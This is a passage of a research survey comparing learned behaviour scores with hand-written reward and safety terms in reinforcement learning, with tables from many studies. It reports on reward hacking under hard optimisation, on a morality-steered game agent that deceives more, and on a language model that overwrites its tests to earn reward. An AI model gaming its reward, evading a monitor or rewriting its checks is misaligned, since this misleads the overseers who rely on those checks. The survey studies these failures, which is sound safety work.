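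| CDT, a sequence model given the cost limit | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag, which uses a multiplier | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| TraC | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

Only TraC and imitation of safe recordings kept the average cost within the limit in all three groups, and TraC earned more reward. The labels came from recorded costs, not people, so the experiment shows that one correct label per trajectory can be enough, but it didn't test whether people would label correctly.

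### Combining preferences with safety labels

The same three researchers then replaced the recorded rewards and costs with judgements of the kind people could give. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that Safe RLHF suits language models better than robots, because small errors in a learned reward and cost add up over a long run. Their method, PreSa, learns neither a reward nor a cost. It trains the policy directly on judgements of which of two short segments does the task better and whether each one is safe.

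PreSa scores segments with the policy's own probabilities, as TraC does. It models the preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. For the safety labels, it compares each score with the average over all segments, so safe segments should score above the average and unsafe ones below. Training fits the preferences as well as possible while a multiplier keeps the average probability of a correct safety label above a threshold δ.

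This threshold limits classification errors on stored segments, not how often the agent behaves unsafely. Raising δ still makes the agent more cautious. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 reduced the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

For the main tests, a program judged 10,000 pairs of segments using their recorded rewards and costs. It scaled the cost limit to segment length, so a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps became 2 over 100 steps. This is stricter than the original limit, because a run with a cost of 10 in one segment and none elsewhere is within the overall limit but still contains an unsafe segment.

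| Method | Safety Gymnasium (10 tasks) | BulletGym (4 tasks) | MetaDrive (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for "safe and preferred" | 0.10 / 0.82 | 0.06 / 1.70 | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| Imitate safe segments only | 0.28 / 1.20 | 0.39 / 2.42 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| Safe RLHF, adapted to use CDT | 0.24 / 1.50 | 0.53 / 1.71 | 0.39 / 1.28 |
| PreSa | 0.22 / 0.78 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.44 |

PreSa stayed within the limit on 14 of these 17 tasks, and the adapted Safe RLHF did so on five. However, PreSa lost a good deal of reward, especially on BulletGym. Merging the two judgements into one label produced agents that did almost nothing useful.

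The researchers also collected human judgements on two simulated driving tasks, an intersection and a U-turn. People rated 85% of PreSa's drives as safe, compared with 63% for the adapted Safe RLHF and 77% for a policy trained on overall preferences alone. This is consistent with Dai and colleagues' case for asking separate questions, but people rated at most a few dozen drives per method, so the eight-point lead over the policy trained on overall preferences could be due to chance.

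### Judging dangerous behaviour without performing it

People can judge only what they are shown, so the warehouse designers would have to film dangerous crossings to collect judgements of them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method, ReQueST, that avoids this by asking people to judge simulated behaviour. ReQueST trains a simulator on recordings of the environment and uses it to create trajectories. A person then labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Because every step has its own label and every label has a fixed reward, neither the credit problem nor the missing zero arises.

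ReQueST looks for four kinds of trajectory:

- those on which several copies of the score disagree
- those with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal reward hacking before the agent is deployed
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which provide examples of unsafe behaviour
- those least like anything already labelled.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without entering a trap. It started near the goal during training and near the trap during testing. ReQueST's score identified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Scores trained on real trajectories had no examples of the trap in their data, and agents using them failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues designed the experiment to produce this contrast, and the labels came from a program with access to the true rewards rather than from people. The simulator was trained on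 random exploration, which can itself be dangerous, though Reddy and colleagues suggest using recordings of careful people instead.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues tried this with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022). Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena, trying not to fall off its edge, to provide data for the learned simulator. Judging the simulator's clips took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at every moment. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because the curves alone would have taught the agent to stand next to one.

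The ReQueST agent typically ate two of the three apples. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Its penalty for falling was 1, and penalties of 5 and 10 stopped it from learning the task. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them contractors' mistakes while exploring.

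Rahtz and colleagues also point out where the method may fail. Some tasks have no nearly unsafe states to learn from. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it lets go. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe behaviour, but they may not be able to if future systems find subtle ways to tamper with their own rewards.

Searching for useful trajectories is also slow. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured more than three minutes of computing for each 50-step clip in a car-racing game, or about four hours for the 75 clips that ReQueST needed. Instead, they had a person drive in the learned simulator for five minutes, including deliberately driving onto the grass. With the same kind of labels, the human-driven clips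 led to somewhat higher returns than ReQueST (p = 0.06) and no difference in time spent off the road.

The full method, DROPJ, asks people to compare clips and to say whether each one is safe. If both clips are safe, training aims for a predicted probability of 75% that people prefer the chosen one, which means a score difference of 1.1. If only one is safe, the target is 100%. No finite difference can reach that, so training pushes the two scores as far apart as it can. After 500 comparisons, or about 66 minutes of work, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with comparisons alone. It also slowed down for bends and earned a lower return.

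The learned score appeared to depend partly on colour. The car still drove well when the researchers recoloured either the road or the grass, but much worse when they recoloured both. Kazantzidis and colleagues could corrupt the answers to 60% of the comparisons between two safe clips with little effect, but when they corrupted more than about 15% of those involving an unsafe clip, the car could no longer drive safely.

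## How do learned scores and hand-written terms compare on the same task?

A learned behaviour score can fit people's judgements well and still train a worse agent than a few hand-written penalties. Training agents both ways on the same task shows whether this happens, and researchers have done so with walking robots, text adventure games and simulated runners.

### A robot that walks like a dog

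A four-legged robot rewarded only for moving at a commanded speed learns in simulation to vibrate its legs and slam its feet into the ground. Errors in the simulated physics let it follow the command accurately this way, but the same behaviour could damage a real robot. Designers often prevent it by adding a long list of hand-written terms to the reward.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, compared a hand-written list of 13 terms from an existing system with a score learned from 4.5 seconds of a German Shepherd's recorded movements. Twelve of the terms were penalties, for example for bouncing up and down or for hitting something with any part other than a foot, and the other rewarded long steps. The weights ranged from 0.00000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for bending a joint past its limit.

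The learned score uses adversarial motion priors (AMP), a method from computer animation. A neural network called a discriminator receives two successive states of a body and outputs a number D. Training adjusts the network to minimise

average of (D − 1)² over the dog's movements + average of (D + 1)² over the robot's movements,

so D moves towards 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot. An extra term makes training more stable. The robot then earns

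style reward = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4),

which is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0 and 0 when D = −1.

The robot and the discriminator train at the same time. Leaving aside the extra term, the best output for any movement is

D = (dog's frequency − robot's frequency) / (dog's frequency + robot's frequency).

If a leg swing is three times as common in the dog's recordings as in the robot's behaviour, D is 0.5 and the style reward is 0.94. If a foot stamp is three times as common in the robot's behaviour, D is −0.5 and the reward is 0.44, so training makes stamping rarer. Once the robot moves exactly as the dog does, every movement earns 0.75. The score therefore depends on the robot's current behaviour as well as the dog's.

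Escontrela and colleagues still had to weigh style against speed, and they set the total reward to 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times the reward for following commands. They measured energy use as the cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by weight times speed.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of transport, learned style | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
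| Cost of transport, written terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, neither | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Actual speed, learned style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Actual speed, written terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Actual speed, neither | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |

The learned style used 21–32% less energy than the hand-written terms. With the learned style, the robot ran a little slower than commanded, while with the written terms it mostly ran a little faster. This difference in speed does not explain the saving, because the learned style used less energy even at a higher speed. Its cost of transport was 1.12 at 1.52 m/s, compared with 1.40 at 1.28 m/s for the written terms.

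The learned score and the hand-written terms both acted through the reward, so this comparison is fairer than most. But it covers only one set of hand-written terms, which penalised motor torque very lightly. A set tuned to save energy might have narrowed the gap.

Escontrela and colleagues suggest that the robot learned efficient habits that dogs evolved. When they raised the commanded speed from 1 to 2 m/s, it switched from a pace to a canter without a hand-written rule about gaits. The trained policy could also follow speeds and turns that were not in the recordings, including on a real robot.

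### What walking robots use now

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use learned and hand-written terms together. *TAGA* (2026) adds a learned style reward to hand-written safety penalties for a humanoid robot. *SWAP* (2026), on robot parkour, combines a learned style reward with at least 12 hand-written terms, including a collision penalty. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that the learned term makes training much less sensitive to the weights of the hand-written terms, so the same weights can be reused for several training runs with little adjustment.

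Hand-written terms can also produce the demonstrations for a learned score. In *PALO*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025) first trained a four-legged robot on flat ground with written terms, then recorded its gait as the reference for a discriminator. The discriminator made little difference on flat ground. On stairs and among obstacles, robots trained without it kept colliding and almost never finished, while robots trained with it completed every test. They ran only five tests with the same random seed, so the results may vary more than these tests suggest.

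Adding a learned score to written terms can also make parts of a robot's performance worse. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) started with written terms for posture, smoothness and effort and added a discriminator trained on 127 clips of people walking. At matched speeds, the cost of transport fell by about 12%. But the average speed error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 m/s, and the share of test runs in which the robot got stuck rose from 0.02% to 16%.

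The stuck rate varied widely across the three training runs. The robot also handled sideways commands badly, possibly because the clips showed only forward walking. When Choi and colleagues added a training schedule that tilted gravity at first to help the robot step forward, the robot got stuck in 4.6% of runs and the energy saving rose to 19%.

*Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a more serious failure, in which a robot trained with both a full set of written style terms and a discriminator followed commands poorly or lost its gait. The paper suggests that the discriminator favoured movements suited to flat ground while the written terms also constrained the feet, which left the robot little room to adapt to rough terrain. This combination was a baseline for the paper's own method, so it may have been tuned less.

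A discriminator can assess only what its inputs describe. Most motion scores use positions and velocities, which leave out the forces between the feet and the ground. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a discriminator on momentum and contact forces, using calculated rather than recorded reference movements. The resulting robot withstood pushes about 17% stronger than one trained with standard AMP could, and recovered in roughly half the time.

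Learned motion scores are also hard to adjust. *HuMBLE* (2026) notes that they influence behaviour only indirectly and that training is sensitive to how designers scale the reward and build the discriminator. For example, a designer who wants to change how a robot swings its arms has no arm-swing weight to adjust.

*FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that is trained once on human movement and then kept fixed. While the robot trains, an algorithm takes the last 0.2 seconds of its movement, adds random noise and uses the model to turn the result back into realistic movement. The closer the robot's movement was to this corrected version, the more reward it earns. Designers can see from the correction which part of the body is wrong and change how much that part counts toward the reward. They can also reuse the model for other tasks, whereas a discriminator has to be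 trained again with every new policy.

The model can also take the task into account. For tennis, Cheng and colleagues gave it the point where the robot should hit the ball and the time left until contact. One policy then learned both forehand and backhand strokes, which it did not do with the task reward alone or with a model that lacked this information.

*LoComposition* (2026) trains a four-legged robot without a learned style score. It uses constraints on the robot's operating limits and a term for energy use, and reports efficient walking on varied terrain.

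### A conscience for text adventures

For walking robots, the learned score replaced a list of penalties that designers could write fairly quickly. Moral behaviour in a story is much harder to cover with rules, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) wrote such rules for *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. The rules cover 25 text adventure games, in which a player types commands such as "open door" and reads what happens.

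The games contain more than 400,000 lines of code. A team of computer science students spent six months reading them and marking every line that produces a morally significant event. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the player or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder scores 3 and theft scores 2. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 events agreed on the seriousness of 95% of them.

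The learned alternative was a language model that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on people's moral judgements of everyday situations. It received each command as a short sentence, such as "I steal the lamp", and scored how immoral the command was. Commands that scored above a threshold counted as immoral.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared two ways to penalize immoral commands. The agent chooses among possible commands by estimating how much future reward each will bring. One method subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the agent carries out an immoral command. The other subtracts 10 from the estimated value of every immoral command before the agent chooses.

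Suppose the agent estimates that stealing a lamp is worth 5 points and asking for it is worth 4. It chooses each command with probability proportional to e raised to its estimated value, so it steals the lamp 73% of the time. If designers alter the reward, the agent must steal a few times before its estimate falls to 4.5, and even then it steals 62% of the time. If they alter the choice instead, the value of stealing drops to −5 immediately and the agent steals about once in 8,000 choices, so this method works almost like a shield.

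One advantage of altering the reward is that designers can apply the penalty after seeing what an action led to. For example, whether it is wrong to pull a lever may depend on what the lever does.

Each immorality figure below is the total seriousness of the harm an agent did to others in one game. Completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned.

| Source of the judgement | How it acted | Immorality | Completion |
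|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Learned classifier | Altered reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Learned classifier | Altered choice | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Hand annotations | Altered reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Hand annotations | Altered choice | 0.13 | 3.52% |

This experiment varies the source and the enforcement separately. The annotations did better than the classifier under both types of enforcement, which matches Li and Shi's result with a written rule and a small learned judge. Altering the agent's choices instead of its reward cut immorality by 90% with the annotations but by only 12% with the classifier. Stronger enforcement helps only with behaviour that the measure detects, and the classifier missed much of the immoral behaviour.

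The comparison favours the annotations because Hendrycks and colleagues also used them to measure immorality. If the students overlooked an event, it would neither give a reason to stop the agent nor count against it afterwards.

The classifier's main handicap was that it received only the command and nothing about the situation. Given one immoral command and one harmless one, it scored the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It also depended partly on the manual annotations, which the researchers used to choose a threshold that would flag 10% of harmless commands.

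With no threshold and a penalty proportional to the raw score, immorality was 2.42 and completion fell to 3.08%. This penalised many harmless commands slightly, which disturbed the agent's choices.

The average also combines very different results from different games. When the classifier altered the agent's choices, two of the 25 games accounted for about half of the total reduction in immorality, and immorality rose in three others.

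Steering the agent appeared to reduce its performance very little, but every agent earned less than 4% of the available points, so there were few points to lose. Expert players who finished the games had an average immorality of 14.12, and 17% of the actions that earned them points were immoral. A more capable agent would probably face a sharper trade-off between winning and behaving well.

### When the steered agent deceives more

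Pan and colleagues repeated the idea in 2023 on MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 story games in which players choose from a list of options at each step. They labelled the options and scenes for 13 kinds of wrongdoing. They trained a classifier on the same collection of everyday moral judgements and used it to lower the estimated value of options it scored as immoral.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) compared an agent steered by a classifier with the same kind of agent without one. The steered agent behaved better overall and on 10 of the 13 kinds of wrongdoing, such as killing and stealing. It did worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing.

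Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the training judgements did not clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong, while MACHIAVELLI counts both as deception. They also point out that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option. They could not check either explanation against the data.

Steering may also lead the agent to substitute one kind of wrongdoing for another. If a guard blocks the way and the classifier discourages attacking him, the agent can still get past by lying to him. The agent would then have replaced a behaviour that the classifier detects with one that it misses, even though nothing in training rewarded lying directly. A single average across all kinds of wrongdoing would not reveal this, so designers need to measure each kind separately.

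Pan and colleagues also tested language-model agents that simply received written instructions to behave morally. According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, the instructed agents did slightly worse than uninstructed agents on deception but better on all 12 other kinds of behaviour.

### Writing tests and learning the score

In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025), designers write two kinds of test for whole trajectories, and an algorithm works out the reward. A pass-or-fail test checks whether the trajectory meets a requirement, and an indicative test gives a number that helps the agent improve.

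For a simulated two-legged runner, the pass-or-fail tests require the torso to stay within about 26 degrees of upright, its height to stay above 1.2, and the average speed to reach 8. The indicative tests count the steps at which the torso is upright enough and those at which it is high enough, and calculate the average speed.

The algorithm uses these results to decide which of two trajectories is better:

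1. If both pass every test, they tie.
2. Otherwise, the one that passes more tests is better.
3. If they pass equally many, the algorithm goes through the tests from the least often passed to the most often passed. The first test that only one trajectory passes decides.
4. If they pass exactly the same tests, the indicative results decide, starting with the one on which the agent has improved least.

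A program makes these comparisons, so nobody has to watch clips. A neural network then learns from them to score whole trajectories, using the Bradley–Terry model. A second network divides each trajectory's score among its steps so that the agent gets a reward for every action.

Suppose the warehouse designers write one test for staying off the walkway and another for delivering within three minutes, but the long route takes four. Each route then passes only one test. Early in training the robot usually takes the shortcut, so it rarely passes the walkway test, and the algorithm favours the long route. Once the robot usually takes the long route, it rarely passes the time test, and the algorithm favours the shortcut again. When requirements conflict, the method treats a safety test like any other unless designers change the priorities, which Yu and colleagues note can be adapted to the task.

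The experiments compared two versions of the method, which differ in how they stabilise the learned score, with the handcrafted rewards that come with the simulated tasks. The experiments used only quantities that already appeared in those rewards.

| Task | Measure (target) | Handcrafted reward | Tests, version 1 | Tests, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged standing | Height (1.2) | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.25 |
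| Two-legged running | Height (1.2) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Two-legged running | Speed (8) | 6.80 | 6.78 | 6.45 |
| Cheetah running | Speed (10) | 9.44 | 9.56 | 9.88 |
| Four-legged running | Speed (5) | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.56 |

All the agents kept their torsos upright enough on the tasks that required it. The clearest difference was in two-legged running. The handcrafted reward weighted height three times as heavily as uprightness, but the agent trained on it still ran too low. Agents trained with the tests ran high enough and lost little or no speed.

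No method reached the target speed on any running task, so no agent passed every test on those tasks. The test-trained runners also varied more from moment to moment, and they learned more slowly at first because the score had to be learned too. When Yu and colleagues switched to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, test-trained agents matched those trained on the handcrafted reward on several tasks but did much worse on others.

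Designers who use the tests don't have to choose weights, but they still have to choose thresholds, which also involve trade-offs. With the target speed at 8, tightening the limit on the torso's lean from about 26 to 8 degrees reduced the runner's average speed from 7.34 to 5.55. But adding a requirement was easy. A test that the torso must reach a height of 1.5 at some point made the runner jump, and nobody had to adjust the other requirements.

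### Effort, coverage and inspection

The measures differ in the work they require and in what designers can check.

| Measure | What designers supply | What it covers | What they can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written walking terms | 13 terms and their weights | Only the listed events | Every term separately |
| Learned dog style | 4.5 seconds of recordings and the balance between style and task | Anything visible in positions and velocities | The score of a movement, but no reason for it |
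| Game annotations | Six months of expert reading | Every marked event in 25 games | The exact line of code and its label |
| Morality classifier | Existing moral judgements, a threshold and a penalty | Any command in words, without its context | Its scores on example commands |
| Tests with a learned score | Tests and thresholds | Only the tested quantities | The tests, but not the learned reward |

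The dog recordings saved the most effort because a short clip contains a lot of information about how to move. That information was useful because a dog's body is fairly similar to the robot's and the designers wanted the robot to move like a dog. A recording of acceptable driving would give much less information about which risks a driver must never take, since a few seconds of ordinary traffic contain no emergencies.

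The annotations took by far the most work, and none of it carries over to another game. A classifier trained on everyday judgements can score commands in a game that nobody has annotated, as it did in MACHIAVELLI. But without annotations, no one would have noticed that the steered agent deceived more. So although a learned score takes less work, researchers may still need to check it against a written measure, at least on a sample of the tasks.

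Pass-or-fail tests could serve the same purpose. Designers could train a robot with a learned style score, then test it for collisions and joint-limit violations. A failed test would show which requirement the robot broke, even if the designers could not tell why its style score was high.

### Whether the scores last

None of these studies trained an agent for much longer to test whether its score would stop reflecting good behaviour. Some were more likely than others to detect such a change.

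Escontrela and colleagues trained their robot for 4 billion steps, or about 4.2 years of simulated time. The discriminator kept learning throughout, so when the robot developed a new movement, the discriminator could learn that the dog never moved that way. This makes distribution shift less of a problem. A fixed motion model such as the one in *FMP* is easier to reuse but cannot adapt to new movements. The energy measurements provide a check that does not rely on the discriminator, but they cover only the finished robot and do not show whether further training would have helped or harmed it.

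The morality classifier stayed fixed while the agents trained for 15,000 steps. The steered agents behaved better than the unsteered ones at every stage, so there was no sign that they were learning to get around it. But they were also poor players, and a stronger agent might learn that the classifier lowers the value of "steal the lamp" but not "pick up the lamp", even when both commands do the same thing. Any immoral command that the classifier misses still earns the game's full reward, so longer training would reinforce it.

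In test-driven reinforcement learning, the score keeps changing as the agent produces new trajectories, which should help correct some errors. However, the table's results come from the point in training when each agent earned its highest return, so they would not show if an agent later found a way to raise its learned score while running worse.

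## What happens when an agent is trained hard against a learned score?

Suppose the warehouse designers test their behaviour score on 1,000 deliveries and it gets one wrong, an error rate of 0.1%. In that delivery, the robot crossed the walkway in reverse, which the score rated as harmless.

The designers subtract 3 for every crossing the score detects, so a forward crossing is worth 7 and the long route 8. A reverse crossing avoids the penalty and earns the full 10. At first the robot reverses across the walkway on 0.1% of deliveries and takes the long route on the rest. If each round of training multiplies the odds of reversing by e (about 2.7), the robot's behaviour changes as follows:

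| Rounds of training | Reverse crossings (the score's error) | Average reward | Average reward if the score made no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | 2% | 8.04 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 13% | 8.26 | 7.87 |
| 7 | 52% | 9.05 | 7.48 |
| 10 | 96% | 9.91 | 7.04 |
| 14 | 99.9% | 10.00 | 7.00 |

The learned score stays the same, but its error rate rises from 0.1% to 99.9% because the robot now almost always does the one thing the score gets wrong. The average reward rises throughout, so designers who watch only that number will think training is going well.

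Training on a flawed score can also help before it does harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The first two each appear 49% of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but it has an irrelevant feature that the reward favours. The rewards for the three outputs are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Moderate training mostly shifts the model from the second output to the first, which raises average acceptability from 0.74 to about 0.86. Harder training shifts it to the third, and average acceptability falls to 0.4.

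### What a low test error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when a low test error is enough to prevent this. They measure a policy's performance by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

Their first result is encouraging. If the data give some probability to every action in every situation, there is always an error low enough to keep regret below any chosen limit. In a summary written for the forum LessWrong, Fluri gives a formula for how low. When every delivery is a separate choice, it simplifies to

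error < (share of the rarest behaviour in the data × regret limit) / √2,

where the error is the average gap between the learned and true rewards, as a fraction of the true reward's range.

In the warehouse, true rewards range from 0 for parking to 8 for the long route. Always reversing across the walkway has a true reward of 7, so its regret is 1/8. The score overrates reversing by 3, or 3/8 of the range, but only in one delivery per 1,000, so its average error is 0.0375%. If reversing is the rarest behaviour in the data, the formula guarantees a regret below 1/8 only when the average error is below 0.0088%.

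The rarest behaviour matters most because mistakes about it add the least to the average. The formula is close to the best possible, since no guarantee of this kind can allow an error more than √2 times as large as the formula allows. A language model can give so many different answers that the rarest have probabilities far below one in a billion, which makes the required error too small to reach in practice.

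The second result assumes a fixed permitted error, such as 0.1%. If some bad policy's behaviour makes up less than 0.1% of the data, a score can stay within that error and still rank the policy first, by hugely overrating that behaviour and being accurate everywhere else.

Collecting more examples of the bad behaviour would solve the problem for that policy. But if there are 1,000 bad policies with no behaviour in common, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the data, so no dataset can rule them all out. Fluri argues that chatbots may have this problem, because a harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles, and at least one of them will be rare in the training data.

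These worst-case results prove that a dangerous score could pass the test, but they do not estimate how often training would produce one. Fluri notes that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many failures in practice have this cause.

### Staying close to the original policy

The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from the one that produced the score's training data. Designers measure the distance with the KL divergence, which is the average of

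log(new policy's probability of an action / original policy's probability)

over the actions the new policy takes. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this distance, where the designers choose β. The best policy under this rule multiplies the original probability of each behaviour by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

The warehouse robot would reverse across the walkway on 75% of deliveries with β = 0.25, but on only 0.7% with β = 1. A large β helps, but also holds back improvements the designers want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection and proposes penalising the size of the policy's gradient instead, to steer training towards regions where the score is accurate.

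The protection also depends on how large the score's mistakes are. If the score gave reversing a reward of 20 instead of 10, the robot would reverse on 99% of deliveries even with β = 1.

Fluri and colleagues prove that the guarantees have the same weakness with such a penalty. If the error is low enough, the trained policy has less regret than the original. But for any fixed error and any fixed β, large regret remains possible if some bad behaviour is rare enough under the original policy. They also prove a version for RLHF, where the data are comparisons between the original model's answers.

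The penalty fails for rare behaviours because, as a behaviour gets rarer, the penalty grows much more slowly than the score's possible error. Switching entirely to a behaviour with original probability p incurs a penalty of β × log(1/p), while a score with average error ε can overrate that behaviour by as much as ε/p. Suppose ε is 0.1% of the reward range. For a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 trajectories, the penalty is 6.9β, and the score can overrate it by the full range of rewards. For one that occurs once in a million, the penalty only doubles, to 13.8β, but the score can overrate it by 1,000 times the range.

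Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors in a learned score, where very large mistakes are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. If the errors are light-tailed, designers can make the best policy as useful as they like by relaxing the KL penalty. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed, which is some evidence that the worst case is unusual, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

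### How much training the data can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. It builds on a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which found that true quality rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levels off or falls.

In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, they prove that

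improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling.

When p = 1, the improvement can be at most 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum by only 37%. With 300,000 comparisons, allowing a KL divergence above about 13 cannot raise the maximum further and gives the policy more room to exploit the score's mistakes.

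To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, then used these models to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The square root of log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the best quality achieved, though for the smallest model, log M without the square root fitted about equally well. These experiments mostly selected among existing responses rather than training a policy, so the right KL limit for reinforcement learning may differ.

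### Stopping before the true reward falls

Another option is to stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) measured how often this would help in their paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They built small simulated environments, each with a true reward and several imperfect versions of it, and trained policies increasingly hard on the imperfect versions. In 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure is not an estimate of how often the same thing happens with scores learned from people.

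Their explanation is geometric. In a simple example, a robot has 60 minutes to deliver parcels. A small parcel takes one minute and a large one takes two. The learned score gives 1 point for any parcel, but the true value is 1 for a small parcel and 3 for a large one.

The robot starts out idle and improves by delivering more small and large parcels in equal numbers, because that raises its score fastest. Its hour is full at 20 of each, which score 40 points but are really worth 80. It can then gain points only by swapping one large parcel for two small ones, which adds 1 to the score and takes 1 off the true value. It ends up with 60 small parcels, which score 60 and are worth 60.

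While the robot had spare time, the learned score and the true reward were similar enough that raising one also raised the other. Once the spare time ran out, the time limit forced training to change direction. A larger problem has many such limits, and the true reward may start to fall when training reaches any of them.

Karwowski and colleagues' rule for when to stop needs an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the example, the score values small and large parcels at (1, 1) and the true reward values them at (1, 3). Drawn as arrows, these are 27° apart. The rule is to stop when

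score gained per unit of change in behaviour < sin(angle) × length of the score's arrow.

The limit on the right-hand side is 0.63. The robot gains 1.41 per unit at first but only 0.45 once it starts swapping parcels, which is below the limit, so the rule stops training at 20 of each. If the designers had assumed an angle of at most 15°, the limit would have been 0.37, and training would have continued to the end.

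Stopping can also lose reward when the score is accurate. If all parcels really were worth the same, the robot would have delivered 40 when it could have delivered 60. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward but lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. Designers would also have to estimate the angle, perhaps by asking experts to evaluate some of the agent's behaviour.

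### Training a new agent on a frozen score

Christiano and colleagues kept updating their score with new comparisons during training. Once a score looks good, designers might want to freeze it and use it to train other agents.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, learned a score alongside one agent, froze it, and trained new agents on it from scratch. In the simulated HalfCheetah task, they varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons used to learn the score the same. With more training, the original agents did better, but the new agents trained on their scores did worse.

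The comparisons may explain this. An agent that trains for longer between comparisons soon runs well, so most of the clips show good running. The score is then based on little information about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with, or about how to get from them to running. McKinney and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, and they saw no clear effect of this kind in their smaller environments.

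One of these environments had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons provided little information about the outer room. A single neural network sometimes gave high scores to places there, and some of the new agents earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

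Averaging helps because the networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data. If one network overrates a spot by 10 points and the other four score it correctly, the average overrates it by only 2. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so testing those agents would not have revealed the problem.

The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward, and the tasks were simple. Even so, designers who plan to reuse a score should train at least one new agent on it and check that agent's behaviour without relying on the score.

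### Training a language model against monitors

Wong and colleagues ran the most thorough test so far of penalising a language model with a learned monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks, each with a loophole in its reward.

| Task | Reward for doing it properly | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the tests also earns the 3 |
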